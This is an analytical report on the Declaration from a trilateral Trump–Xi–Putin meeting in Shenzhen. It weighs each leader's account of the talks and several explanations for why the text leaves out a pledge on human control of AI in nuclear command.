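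The first half of the sentence on nuclear war is a judgement about what such a war would lead to, and the second half is a loose rule. The leaders do not promise never to use nuclear weapons first, which is the declared policy of China but not of the United States or Russia. They also do not give up threatening nuclear use to deter an attack, and they name no step that would make a war less likely.

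The sentence is mainly about what leaders intend. A war that began with a false warning would break the rule without anyone having decided to. Preventing such a war depends on nuclear command and control, which point 4 does not cover.

"Will conduct" is the firmest verb in the Declaration, but its object is "a dialogue", which can take place without producing an agreement. The first of the dialogue's two subjects is "reducing nuclear risks", a phrase that usually refers to steps that make nuclear use less likely without cutting arsenals, such as hotlines or launch notification. Stevenson's report that the countries had committed to more talks about nuclear disarmament therefore goes further than the text, which does not mention disarmament.

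The second subject is "preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". Diplomats normally use "proliferation" to mean the spread of weapons to countries that do not have them, which is a more comfortable subject for the three nuclear powers than their own weapons. Some also apply the word to the growth of existing arsenals, and the United States could try to use that reading to raise China's build-up in the talks. Beijing is unlikely to accept it.

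The Declaration does not mention AI, human control or nuclear command in its preamble or in any of its points, nor does it use the Trump administration's term "Super Intelligence". The Chinese text omits them too. AI in nuclear command would fit under "reducing nuclear risks", but the leaders did not include it there. Xinhua listed UN reform, energy security, the jurisdiction of the ICC and the reduction of nuclear risks as the subjects on which the leaders had reached consensus.

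A government could later argue that the "nuclear risks" in point 4 or the "global challenges" in point 1 include AI. Both phrases are broad enough to cover AI, but also cyberattacks, missile defence and most other dangers, so they do not show that the drafters had AI in mind. Nor do they justify calling the subject "deferred".

### An old sentence and a new dialogue

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made the sentence on nuclear war a joint American and Soviet position in Geneva in November 1985. The leaders of the five permanent members of the Security Council adopted it too on 3 January 2022. They included Xi and Putin, but the American president was then Biden. The Shenzhen text therefore adds Trump's name to a position that the United States already held. That has some value, since presidents do not always uphold their predecessors' statements on nuclear policy, and Trump had ordered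 the Pentagon in 2025 to resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with China and Russia.

The White House's *Joint statement of the leaders of the five nuclear-weapon States* (2022) sets out other positions alongside that sentence. The five leaders held that nuclear weapons should serve defence and deterrence, stressed the importance of keeping to existing agreements on non-proliferation, disarmament and arms control, and said they wanted to create conditions for disarmament. They also said they intended to maintain their national measures against the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

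This last item comes closer to nuclear command and control than anything in the Declaration. Measures against unauthorised use include the codes and procedures that stop anyone but the leader from ordering a launch. The same concern could easily have led to a ban on launches by a machine. The leaders did not repeat that passage or the one on disarmament in Shenzhen.

The formula's record since 2022 is a reason not to expect much from repeating it. Croucher notes that Russia invaded Ukraine fifty-two days after the five-power statement and began to hint at nuclear use. China's arsenal has also kept growing. None of this strictly contradicts the formula, because no nuclear war has taken place. A leader can threaten to use nuclear weapons, or build more of them, and still say that the purpose is to prevent a war that nobody could win.

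The second sentence of point 4 also has a precedent. The closing lines of the 2022 statement express a resolve to "pursue constructive dialogue with mutual respect" (official American record, govinfo 2022). In Shenzhen the leaders turned this general resolve into an undertaking by three named countries, no longer including Britain and France, to talk about two named subjects. China accepted in a joint text that it would talk about nuclear risks with the United States and Russia together.

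Beijing made a small but real concession by agreeing to hold three-way talks. The concession was easy to make because the agreed subjects leave out the size of China's arsenal, the issue Washington had pressed hardest. Croucher, who thinks the whole Declaration is probably worthless, gives this change too little weight.

The leaders promised a dialogue but, as Croucher observes, gave it no date, venue or agenda. They did not set its level either, so it could consist of meetings between ministers, arms-control specialists or aides on the margins of another summit. Without a date or an agenda, any of the governments can put off the talks or decline to discuss AI, launch notification or warhead numbers, and still maintain that it is keeping its word.

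Reagan and Gorbachev were more specific two years after Geneva. In their 1987 summit statement they welcomed an agreement to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in both capitals, and anyone could later check whether the centres had opened. A single meeting between Chinese, Russian and American diplomats would fulfil the Shenzhen promise as worded.

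## How each government described the result

Putin, Xi and Trump accepted the same Declaration but described the meeting differently. Putin took questions for about an hour that evening and mentioned AI in one answer. Xi spoke through state media about peace between the major powers. Trump set out his aims on camera before the closed talks, then left Shenzhen without commenting on the talks.

### Russia: Putin's list of subjects

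Putin spoke to reporters less than two hours after the talks ended. Ivanov (2026) reproduces the opening exchanges word for word in *Владимир Путин*, on the website of the Russian newspaper Zavtra. Nikita Korzun of the TV channel NTV first asked whether the meeting had been historic in substance, what the leaders had discussed and what would happen next.

Putin listed UN reform, security in the widest sense, the spread of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, freedom of navigation, and the International Criminal Court, which he accused of making political decisions instead of legal ones. He did not list AI, but said there had also been "a number of other questions", without naming them.

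The list was plainly incomplete, though. It left out Ukraine, which Putin had raised in his opening statement, and cuts in nuclear arsenals, which Trump had raised at the same meeting. RIA Novosti's summary of the press conference adds Ukraine, the Middle East and the Korean peninsula to the subjects the leaders discussed. The absence of AI from Putin's first answer is therefore weak evidence that nobody brought it up.

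Two other remarks in that answer suggest how AI might have come up. Putin said the conversation had differed little from "the plenary session itself", probably meaning that morning's meeting of APEC leaders. AI was one of APEC's subjects, and Trump had spoken there about regulating it. Putin was most enthusiastic about the free discussion that followed the prepared statements, and he thought hardly anyone had expected it. If the leaders talked about AI then, they may have done so in general terms and without a draft in front of them.

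Putin later had an obvious chance to mention AI when Zuo Yun of China Media Group, the Chinese state broadcaster, asked which issues were the most promising and where the leaders had made the most progress. Putin praised Xi for proposing the meeting and creating a relaxed atmosphere, then referred back to the topics he had already named. The South China Morning Post's sources had expected AI to be the easiest subject for the three to reach a result on. If they had been right, Putin would have had good reason to say so to a Chinese audience.

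On nuclear weapons, Putin mentioned only the need to stop them spreading. In these answers, he did not bring up the leaders' sentence on nuclear war or the dialogue on nuclear risks that the three governments had promised about two hours earlier. The omission is a little surprising, since Korzun had asked directly what would happen next.

Putin answered that part of the question by saying that only God knew. He hoped the meetings would continue and said that on several key matters there had been "if not an agreement, then mutual understanding". In Sputnik's English version, *International Security Largely Depends on Russia, China, US* (2026), he said the talks had laid the groundwork for further agreements, "whether in this format or some other". He told Zuo that other participants might prepare some of the decisions, which leaves room for talks between experts, but he did not commit to any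 such talks.

Pavel Zarubin of the Rossiya channel asked Putin whether the United States could be trusted to carry out a deal. Putin answered that agreements which are not fully implemented are still better than none. By that standard, a sentence on AI in nuclear command would have been worth having even if nobody could verify compliance.

### Russia: Putin's remarks on AI

In a later answer, Putin said that AI and its development present "various opportunities" and create "various threats", and that the three leaders had talked about this too (Vasilyeva, 2026, *Путин рассказал, что обсуждалось на трехсторонней встрече в Шэньчжэне*, in the Russian parliament's newspaper). According to RT, he went on to say that "in general everyone agreed" on the need to pay attention to certain uses of AI to prevent any threats to security.

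Neither report includes the question he was answering. His word "too" (*тоже*) suggests he was adding the trilateral meeting to an answer about a broader topic. He also talked at the press conference about data centres and their electricity needs, so the reporter had probably asked about AI as a technology and an industry, not about weapons.

Putin said that "everyone agreed" about AI, but by his description the leaders agreed only that a problem deserved attention. He did not mention a rule, a working group or a date. He had used the same phrase in his first answer, when he said that everyone had in general agreed about the International Criminal Court. The Declaration contains a point on the court, but no joint text supports his remark about AI.

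The Russian wording is also vaguer than it looks in English translation. *Безопасность* can mean "security", as in national security, or "safety", as in the safety of an AI system. Putin may have meant military dangers, malfunctioning AI systems or criminal misuse of AI. "Certain uses" could include nuclear command, but also autonomous drones, cyberattacks or faked videos.

A forecast made three days before the meeting suggests how talk of AI could have led to the subject of human control. Alexei Maslov, who directs the Institute of Asian and African Countries at Moscow State University, told Vesti that AI was a very likely topic because China was constantly talking about it. He pointed to Chinese laws on the ethical use of AI, including in security, which are meant to ensure that people make key decisions using their own experience and not only data supplied by AI. He added that Washington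 was worried about China's emphasis on AI in its defence industry.

Such a conversation would have come close to nuclear command. Maslov's version of the principle is broader than a ban on machines launching nuclear weapons, because it also covers how far a decision-maker relies on machine advice. But Maslov is an academic who was predicting the agenda, and he did not claim to know what officials were preparing. He also did not mention nuclear weapons in the remarks about China's laws that Vesti quoted.

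#### Energy and the "global advantage"

According to Prime's *Путин: у России есть энергия для развития ИИ, это ее преимущество* (2026), Putin said that AI and data centres need a lot of energy, and that Russia has an advantage "in this sense" because it is among the leaders in civilian nuclear technology. He also cited its hydrocarbons, hydropower and renewable sources, and called Russia a good partner for countries that want to develop AI. RT made the broader claim that Russia had a "global advantage" in artificial intelligence, but did not quote Putin saying so.

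Kommersant reported more of the economic argument. Putin cited a forecast by international organisations that by 2030 the world's data centres will use about as much energy as Japan does now. He said Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and the internet company Yandex had achieved notable results in AI and were expanding abroad.

Putin connected AI with nuclear power stations that evening. A search for his remarks on "AI" and "nuclear" will find this passage, but it does not concern who may order a launch.

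Putin may have wanted to mention that the three leaders had discussed AI because it placed Russia alongside the United States and China, which, unlike Russia, have leading AI companies. He said he had talked about the dangers of AI with Trump and Xi, then offered Russian energy to everyone who wants to build it. That possible motive is a reason to treat his remark with some care, but hardly a reason to think he made it up. The claim is modest, and the other two leaders were in the room and could contradict it.

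#### The speech of 26 November

A week later, Putin spoke about AI at the AI Journey conference in Russia. Prime quotes him as saying that broad international cooperation on using AI, "including in the social sphere", had been a focus of the APEC summit in Shenzhen. He said AI should benefit society, above all in areas that directly affect people's lives.

Putin was referring to APEC in this speech, so it does not confirm his earlier remark about the trilateral meeting. The two meetings are easy to confuse because the Prime item ends by noting that Putin, Xi and Trump had also held their first three-way meeting in Shenzhen. On 19 November Putin had spoken about threats that the three leaders should watch, while the passage on Shenzhen in this speech was about cooperation and social benefits.

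Much of the other coverage of the speech concerned Russia's own AI plans. According to Moskva 24's *Путин назвал дефицит электроэнергии "бутылочным горлышком" в развитии ИИ* (2026), Putin called the electricity shortage a "bottleneck" for AI and said the technology needs enormous investment with no guarantee of long-term commercial success. The headline of Vedomosti's *Что сказал Путин о стратегии развития ИИ, суверенных моделях и запретах* (2026) lists his other themes as AI strategy, "sovereign" models (those a country develops and controls itself) and bans.

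None of these quotations, from either date, links AI to nuclear command. News reports quoted only parts of the president's 19 November answer, so he could have said more, but it seems unlikely that he spoke directly about nuclear weapons. Russian outlets had reported the possible AI pledge eight days earlier, and his confirmation would have made a much better headline than his statement that safety is a condition for AI development. This is an inference from what reporters chose to quote, and a full transcript could show that it is wrong.

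### China: peace between major powers

Xi addressed nuclear weapons more directly in his opening remarks than Putin did in his first answers. Xi said that "every effort must be made to prevent nuclear war", The Straits Times reported, citing Xinhua. He also raised the Non-Proliferation Treaty and strategic stability, which China can discuss without addressing the size of its own arsenal. He did not take up Trump's call for fewer weapons.

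After the meeting, Xi called the talks positive, constructive and fruitful. He said the three had agreed that major powers should take all countries' legitimate security concerns seriously, that dialogue and negotiation are the right way to resolve differences, and that cooperation is the way to deal with common challenges.

The phrase about legitimate security concerns is standard in Chinese diplomacy. Beijing has used it about the war in Ukraine, where it suggests that Russia had real grievances about NATO. The Declaration does not contain the phrase, so Xi was attributing to Trump a position that Trump had not accepted in the joint text. A government can do this much more easily in its own summary than in a document all three have to approve.

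None of these remarks is specifically about AI, though "challenges" could include it, along with climate change, terrorism and much else. Xinhua's list of subjects on which the leaders had reached consensus is more informative, because it is specific and omits AI. China hosted the meeting and likes to present itself as a leader in the international regulation of AI, so it would probably have added AI to the list if the three had agreed on anything definite. The list does not contradict Putin, however, since leaders can discuss a subject without reaching consensus.

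Beijing was clearer than Putin about the next step. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said the leaders had agreed to pursue dialogue on nuclear risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump, Putin and Xi Commit to Nuclear-Risk Dialogue in Shenzhen* (2026). The article describes this as bringing the three powers into talks on strategic stability, which is more than the leaders promised. Such talks would normally cover the balance between the three arsenals, including their size, and China had reportedly offered before the summit to discuss transparency in order to avoid them.

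Xi also described the future more hopefully than Putin did. He said, "As long as dialogue does not stop, doors remain open," and compared the meeting to seeds that would take root, blossom and bear fruit, but he gave no timetable for results.

### The United States: Trump's aims before the talks

Trump's account of the meeting comes mostly from before it began. In the opening statements, he said on camera, "We are really making history," and called for fewer nuclear weapons. Cuts do not appear in the Declaration, Putin's list of topics or Xi's reported remarks, and neither Putin nor Xi afterwards described them as something the three had agreed to pursue.

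Trump had lowered expectations a little earlier that day. As he joined Putin for their separate meeting, he said wonderful things could come out of it, "or at least start". The White House then published the Declaration, committing the United States to the dialogue on nuclear risks. That commitment is firmer evidence of American policy than anything Trump said in Shenzhen, but it does not mention AI.

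Press descriptions of the American meetings did include AI. Outlook India's *What Did Trump Discuss With Xi And Putin Before Trilateral Talks?* (2026) gives a single list of topics for Trump's separate meetings with Xi and Putin, which includes "AI cooperation", Ukraine, trade and regional security. AI more likely came up with Xi, since he and Trump had discussed it in September. *APEC Summit LIVE* (Mithun MK and Fathima Zahra H, 2026), a running report for the Indian newspaper The Pioneer, introduced the trilateral meeting as one "on Ukraine, Iran and AI".

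These descriptions make it more plausible that AI came up at some point in Shenzhen, but both are journalists' summaries, and the Pioneer's reflects what the press expected of the meeting. Neither is a US government statement that Trump discussed AI with Xi and Putin together, and Trump's opening remarks do not establish whether he did.

The September conversation could also mislead readers. If Trump and Xi talked about AI alone in Shenzhen, they may have discussed chips, trade or the safety of commercial systems. Even a clear American statement that they discussed AI would not show that they talked about nuclear command or that Putin took part.

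### What became of each item

Based on these accounts, the table sorts the items that officials, journalists and experts had floated before the summit into agreed, discussed only, deferred and dropped. It marks "dropped" as provisional where the only evidence is partial reports of what the leaders said.

| Item floated beforehand | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought | Agreed | Point 4 of the Declaration |
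| Strategic stability | Agreed as an aim | Preamble, without a definition |
| Starting three-way talks on nuclear issues | Agreed | Point 4 promises a dialogue but sets no date and does not mention experts |
| Practical steps to reduce nuclear risks | Deferred | Point 4 makes risk reduction a subject of the promised dialogue |
| Cuts or limits on nuclear arsenals | Discussed only | Trump raised cuts on camera; the Declaration does not mention them |
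| AI in general | Discussed only | Putin's answer to reporters, which RT quotes |
| AI in nuclear command | Dropped (provisional) | Anonymous sources said working groups had considered it; no leader's quoted remarks mention it |
| Transparency about nuclear forces | Dropped (provisional) | One anonymous source reported a Chinese offer; the Declaration does not mention it |
| Launch notification | Dropped (provisional) | The Declaration does not mention it |
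| Ban on cyberattacks | Dropped (provisional) | The Declaration does not mention it |
| War in Ukraine | Discussed only | Putin's opening statement and the summary by RIA Novosti |
| War in Iran | Discussed only | RIA Novosti lists the Middle East; Putin also mentioned freedom of navigation |
| Denuclearisation of the Korean peninsula | Discussed only, at most | RIA Novosti lists the situation on the peninsula, but not its nuclear side |

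The two rows on AI need separate labels because the evidence for them is so different. Putin said on the record, on the evening of the meeting, that the three leaders had talked about AI and broadly agreed that some uses needed attention. The evidence on AI in nuclear command is a newspaper report from eight days before the meeting. Putin's remark doesn't show that the leaders discussed nuclear command, because they could have talked about AI threats without mentioning nuclear weapons.

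"Dropped" may also overstate what is known, because it suggests that someone removed a sentence on human control from a draft. The South China Morning Post's sources said that working groups had considered the subject, but not that they had drafted anything. There is even less reason to think that a draft existed for the ban on cyberattacks. The label would change to "discussed only" if a transcript or an official summary showed that one of the leaders had raised AI in nuclear command.

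Launch notification counts as dropped rather than deferred because the governments assigned only the general subject of risk reduction to the promised dialogue. It is still an obvious candidate for those talks.

The leaders may also have reached a private understanding. They met behind closed doors for about eighty minutes, and Putin distinguished between agreements and mutual understanding. Governments sometimes prefer to keep assurances about nuclear command out of public texts, because a precise promise can reveal how their systems work or lead others to demand proof.

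Still, Trump, Xi and Putin would have had little reason to hide a promise of human control over nuclear weapons. The general principle reveals almost nothing about a command system, and the United States and China had already affirmed it publicly in 2024. Announcing an agreement on it would also have given the leaders an easy success at a meeting that produced few.

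## Earlier positions on AI in nuclear command, and why the Declaration is silent

Before the Shenzhen meeting, all three governments had publicly supported some form of human control in nuclear command, though the wording and scope differed. A joint sentence affirming human control would not have required any of them to change its declared policy, so disagreement over the principle is unlikely to explain why the Declaration omits it. None of the leaders explained the omission in their reported remarks.

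### From California to Lima

Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, during the APEC summit. The South China Morning Post reports that sources had signalled the two countries were close to an agreement on human control over nuclear weapons, but that it fell apart at the last moment. The newspaper does not give a reason.

Cooperation on AI continued in less sensitive areas. In 2024 the United States drafted a UN resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, China drafted one on helping countries build their AI capacity, and each co-sponsored the other's. Russia supported China's resolution.

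Biden and Xi discussed nuclear weapons again in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before and presented it as progress on AI safety.

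The sentence on nuclear weapons does not mention AI, and is connected with it only by appearing in a passage of the readout about AI risks. The drafters in Shenzhen could therefore have added it to the Declaration's point on nuclear weapons without mentioning AI. Its wording is also cautious, since affirming a need for human control is weaker than promising to maintain it.

The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary echoed the point about human control, so the two readouts agreed in substance. They were still separate documents, and Sullivan told reporters only that the agreement would be "reflected in the readout". A year later, in the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), member states nonetheless took note of the phrase as an affirmation by both China and the United States, and urged "other similar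 explicit declarations". China abstained on the resolution.

### Trump and Xi in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, at the White House in September and in Shenzhen in November. AI became more prominent in their talks during the year. In August, Vesti ran a headline saying Trump wanted to discuss AI development with Xi, and in September the two leaders talked about "superintelligence". Outlook India listed AI among Trump's topics in Shenzhen.

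Much of the friction between the United States and China over AI is about technology and trade. American limits on the sale of advanced chips have long irritated Beijing. In the week of the summit, Washington also tightened its rules on remote access to such chips, closing what experts described to Castillo and Kurtenbach as a significant loophole. The timing made it awkward to announce a new understanding on AI, although a sentence about nuclear weapons would not have affected the chip trade.

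Trump and Xi do not appear to have renewed the Lima sentence at any of these meetings. Kimball's speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), given in July, two months after the Beijing talks, listed official statements on human control. For a joint American and Chinese position, he cited the Lima readouts and nothing later. In November, the South China Morning Post reviewed the history and also treated Lima as the latest statement on the subject. The evidence is indirect, but Kimball and the newspaper would both have had good reason to mention a new commitment by Trump.

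### What each government has committed itself to

The official statements differ mainly in how much of the process from warning to launch they cover. Apart from the Lima sentence, the wording in the table comes from the documents that Kimball quotes.

| Government and date | Operative words | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Human control "for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | The information behind a decision, and its execution |
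| US Congress, 2024 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Carrying out the order |
| United States and China, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| Russia, May 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | Nuclear weapons in general |
| United States, 2026 | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | The information behind a decision, and its execution |

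#### United States

The United States has made the most detailed commitments. The 2022 promise on human control comes from a working paper it submitted to the UN with Britain and France, and it closely matches that year's Nuclear Posture Review. In 2023 the State Department put the same promise into the first draft of its Political Declaration on military AI, a set of voluntary guidelines for governments. American officials removed the promise from the current version before the Shenzhen meeting.

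The 2024 law in the table is the defence law for 2025, in which Congress set out the principle of positive human action as a statement of policy.

The Trump administration's report for the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is the most useful document for explaining Shenzhen. In it, the administration promises to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" when the president decides to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Like the 2022 promise, this one also covers what the president is told, so the current administration has unilaterally accepted more than Biden and Xi agreed to.

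The US government has also encouraged the armed forces to use more AI. Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it interpret "vast data streams". The government evidently considers this compatible with keeping a human in the loop.

#### China

In a December 2021 position paper, China called in general terms for weapon systems that use AI to remain under human control. On 3 September 2026, Putin welcomed Xi's proposal that countries work together to develop AI and prevent its dangers, RIA Novosti reported.

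Beijing is much more guarded about nuclear weapons. The Lima sentence leaves it free to use AI in the early-warning network it is building. Alexei Maslov, the Moscow academic who expected AI to come up in Shenzhen, told Vesti that the Americans were worried about China's military use of AI, including in its nuclear arsenals, and that nobody quite knew how such systems would behave.

#### Russia

Russia's position is less clear. It takes part in general discussions of the risks but refuses commitments that would restrict its armed forces, according to the South China Morning Post.

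The newspaper's remark that Russia has not openly backed the American and Chinese position is hard to reconcile with Russia's report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference in May 2026. In it, the Russian government said it ensures a "decisive role" for human involvement and judgement, with strict oversight by the country's top military and political leaders. It called this approach "an immutable constant" in a time of technological progress.

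The newspaper may still be right in a narrower sense. The Russian report gives Russia's account of how it already runs its nuclear forces. It does not promise other governments that this will continue, although the word "immutable" comes close. The phrase "decisive role" also leaves room for machines to play lesser roles. Russia could therefore stand by its report and still refuse to sign a joint commitment.

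### The votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly first took up AI in nuclear command in 2025, in a resolution proposed by Mexico, according to *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, Reaching Critical Will's newsletter on the UN's disarmament committee. The committee approved the resolution on 6 November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. China abstained in the Assembly vote, and the UN record lists the United States and Russia among the nine against, along with Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

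The three governments could withhold support from the resolution without rejecting human control, because it went well beyond the Lima sentence. The UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of entire nuclear command systems, not only of the decision to use the weapons. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies ensuring that no system could start such a decision by itself, and to tell international forums how they carried out those policies, as far as national security allowed. France and Britain opposed the resolution even though it took note of their long-standing policy of human control, so a vote against it is weak evidence that a government rejected the principle.

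*Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a research institute in Singapore, summarises the governments' different reasons. Russia considered it premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear-armed states had discussed it among themselves. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored AI's possible benefits for nuclear command. China only abstained, but its reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear powers. RSIS suspects that the governments also wanted to avoid creating expectations about their conduct, even through a resolution that was not legally binding.

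American policy changed more sharply on a broader resolution on military AI. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024, but in November 2025, under Trump, it was one of five countries to vote against the resolution in committee, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi, while 166 voted in favour. The American delegation warned about "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

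Trump's APEC speech against "globalist" regulation therefore repeated a position that American diplomats had taken at the UN on a military AI resolution. This makes the speech somewhat more relevant to the Declaration than one about commercial regulation alone would be.

The 2025 resolution also put AI in nuclear command on the provisional agenda for the Assembly's next session, which began in September 2026. Diplomats from the three countries therefore had a reason to revisit the subject while their colleagues were preparing for Shenzhen.

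Russia remained cautious about military AI after the summit. On 20 November, Euronews reported that Russia was stalling a UN bid to regulate autonomous weapons, in talks separate from the summit (*Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms*, 2026). Within a week of the summit, a UN committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. Kommersant reported that the draft excluded military uses. The United States and the European Union objected to it, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), so Washington and Moscow disagreed even on a text about civilian AI.

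Other countries have continued to press for human control of nuclear weapons. At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 countries committed to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and warned about AI in nuclear command (Lederer, 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

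### Possible reasons for the omission

The Declaration's silence has five main explanations, all still conjecture: lack of time, a Russian objection, Chinese caution, American dislike of AI rules, and a press report that made the item sound more advanced than it was. The last has the most support, and lack of time the least. The other three are possible, but each has to explain why a government would refuse to say jointly what it had already said elsewhere.

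#### Too little time

On 16 November, Vesti cited media reports that the leaders would meet without an agreed agenda. Only three days remained, and all three delegations had to approve every sentence.

But the United States and China had accepted a usable sentence on human control two years earlier, and Russia would have needed to check only about a dozen words. The drafters also had time to write points on refined fuel and the International Criminal Court, which were less familiar subjects for a joint text of these three countries and at least as hard to word.

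A shortage of time better explains why the leaders did not agree on anything more detailed. Governments build up shared language over successive texts. For example, the *Joint Statement of the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (Xinhua, 2026), which Putin and Xi issued in Beijing on 20 May 2026, refers back to a joint statement of 1996, a treaty of 2001 and another joint statement of 2021. China, Russia and the United States had no comparable series of three-way texts. According to Kimball, they had also never held sustained talks on how each of them applies the principle of human control. In a few weeks they could have copied a sentence, but they could not have written a serious rule on machine advice or early warning.

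#### A Russian objection

If officials did draft a sentence for all three leaders, Russia is the most obvious government to have opposed it. The United States and China had already accepted similar words in their Lima understanding, but Russia had no such understanding with either of them. It also voted against the UN resolution, and before the meeting the South China Morning Post singled it out as wary of formal limits. Its conduct in the talks on autonomous weapons fits the same pattern.

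However, Russia explained its UN vote by saying that the nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter among themselves first, and the three largest nuclear powers had an opportunity to do that in Shenzhen. A Russian diplomat who wanted to refuse would have needed a new argument. The Russian government had also declared human judgement decisive and unchanging in its own report only six months earlier.

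Russia also stood to gain some status. In September, Vesti published a historian's view that it was important for Russia to join the American and Chinese dialogue on AI. A joint sentence would have given Putin a place in that dialogue while requiring almost nothing of him. After the meeting, Putin was the leader who volunteered that AI had come up.

Trump and Xi could also have repeated the Lima sentence without Putin when they met separately earlier that day, but the reported results do not include it. This suggests that Russia was not the only obstacle, since a two-way reaffirmation would have been an easy substitute. The argument is weaker if Moscow objected at the last minute, leaving American and Chinese officials no time to prepare another text.

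Russia may therefore have refused, but the only evidence is how Moscow generally behaves. No official or unnamed source has been reported as saying that Russia blocked a sentence in Shenzhen.

#### Chinese caution

China's reluctance to negotiate about its arsenal may have extended to AI. A promise about nuclear command could lead to questions about how China keeps it. American negotiators might ask which parts of the new early-warning network use AI, or who can override them. China publishes little about its nuclear forces, so it could find these questions more troublesome than the promise. The UN resolution on which China abstained had invited governments to provide this kind of information.

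But China had accepted human control in Lima, and the South China Morning Post's source, who seemed to know Beijing's thinking well, described AI as the easy item. China also agreed in the Declaration to a dialogue on nuclear risks, where the Americans can ask the same awkward questions, so avoiding them would be an odd reason to refuse the sentence on human control.

Deference to Russia is another possible explanation, but little evidence supports it. In their May statement, the two governments describe their relationship as one of "non-alliance", and six months earlier they had voted differently on AI in nuclear command.

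Chinese caution is a more plausible explanation for the silence if the Americans asked for more than the Lima wording. US policy also covers the information that reaches the president, and an American drafter might have tried to include that in the Declaration. Beijing could have accepted human control over the decision but objected to a rule about everything that informs it. Nothing in the public record shows that anyone proposed such a rule.

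#### American dislike of AI rules

Trump is openly hostile to international regulation of AI, and his administration's votes at the UN show that his hostility extends to military uses. Kimball adds that efforts to promote human control through the Political Declaration have stalled in Trump's second term. An American official who saw "AI" in a draft that morning might well have asked whether it contradicted the speech Trump was about to give.

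The Lima sentence also came from Biden, which could have made it less attractive to Trump. But Trump repeated the formula that a nuclear war cannot be won, which Biden had also accepted, though that formula has the advantage of going back to Reagan.

The strongest evidence against this explanation is the administration's own report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference. Although the administration opposed a "global governance regime", it promised in that report to keep a human in the loop in all cases. A pledge by three states about their own weapons would not create an international regulator. Trump was also keen to work with China and Russia on AI, according to Heather Williams. The Lima sentence does not use the term AI, so it could have gone into the Declaration without looking like an AI rule.

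American reluctance would make most sense if the other delegations had attached the commitment on human control to a broader passage on governing AI, and Washington preferred to drop the whole passage. The South China Morning Post had presented the possible commitment as part of a wider programme on "global governance", a phrase almost certain to irritate this administration. This explanation is also a guess, and there may never have been a draft.

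#### An overstated press report

The remaining possible explanation is that the working groups discussed AI in nuclear command but never drafted a sentence on it for the leaders, so there was nothing to veto. The South China Morning Post's sources said only that a commitment could result, and no official confirmed the item beforehand.

Sources also signalled before the 2023 APEC summit that an agreement on human control was near, but none appeared, so such signals warrant caution. People who work on a proposal tend to hear a lot about it and may overestimate how much their leaders care. The parallel is imperfect, because the 2023 agreement reportedly collapsed at the last moment, which suggests it was fairly advanced.

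Earlier US proposals also suggest that AI was not among Washington's priorities for nuclear talks. At the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference in the spring, the American delegation said it had proposed talks among the nuclear powers on "transparency, risk reduction, and nuclear testing", according to Kimball. None of the three leaders is reported to have asked for a commitment on AI in the opening remarks in Shenzhen either. The Declaration may omit AI because nobody insisted on including it, even if all three governments could have accepted it.

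The rest of the Declaration fits this account. Renshaw and Hunnicutt reported that Putin said afterwards it set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply. Croucher notes that Putin and Trump both raised Ukraine at the meeting, but the text does not mention it. The three governments are used to cutting nuclear texts down to what requires nothing of them. At the spring conference, they and the other two recognised nuclear powers forced the removal of passages that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations.

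Still, the sentence on human control would have required almost nothing of them either. The Declaration's modest ambitions explain why it has no detailed rules on AI, but not why the drafters left out a sentence that was ready to use and would have given the leaders something new to announce. Most likely, the item was never as central as the newspaper's sources believed, and no leader wanted it enough to settle the remaining questions of wording. If a draft of the Declaration emerged that included a sentence on human control, this explanation would be much less likely, and an objection by one of the governments would be a better one.

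## What a pledge on human control would have changed

If the drafters in Shenzhen had borrowed the wording that Biden and Xi used in Lima, Point 4 of the Declaration might have included this sentence: "The three heads of state affirm the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons."

In September 2024, about 60 of the 100 countries at a Seoul conference on military AI adopted a non-binding text on human control "for all actions … concerning nuclear weapons employment", according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. China did not sign it, but two months later it accepted the narrower Lima sentence, which, as RSIS points out, does not cover the use of AI elsewhere in nuclear command.

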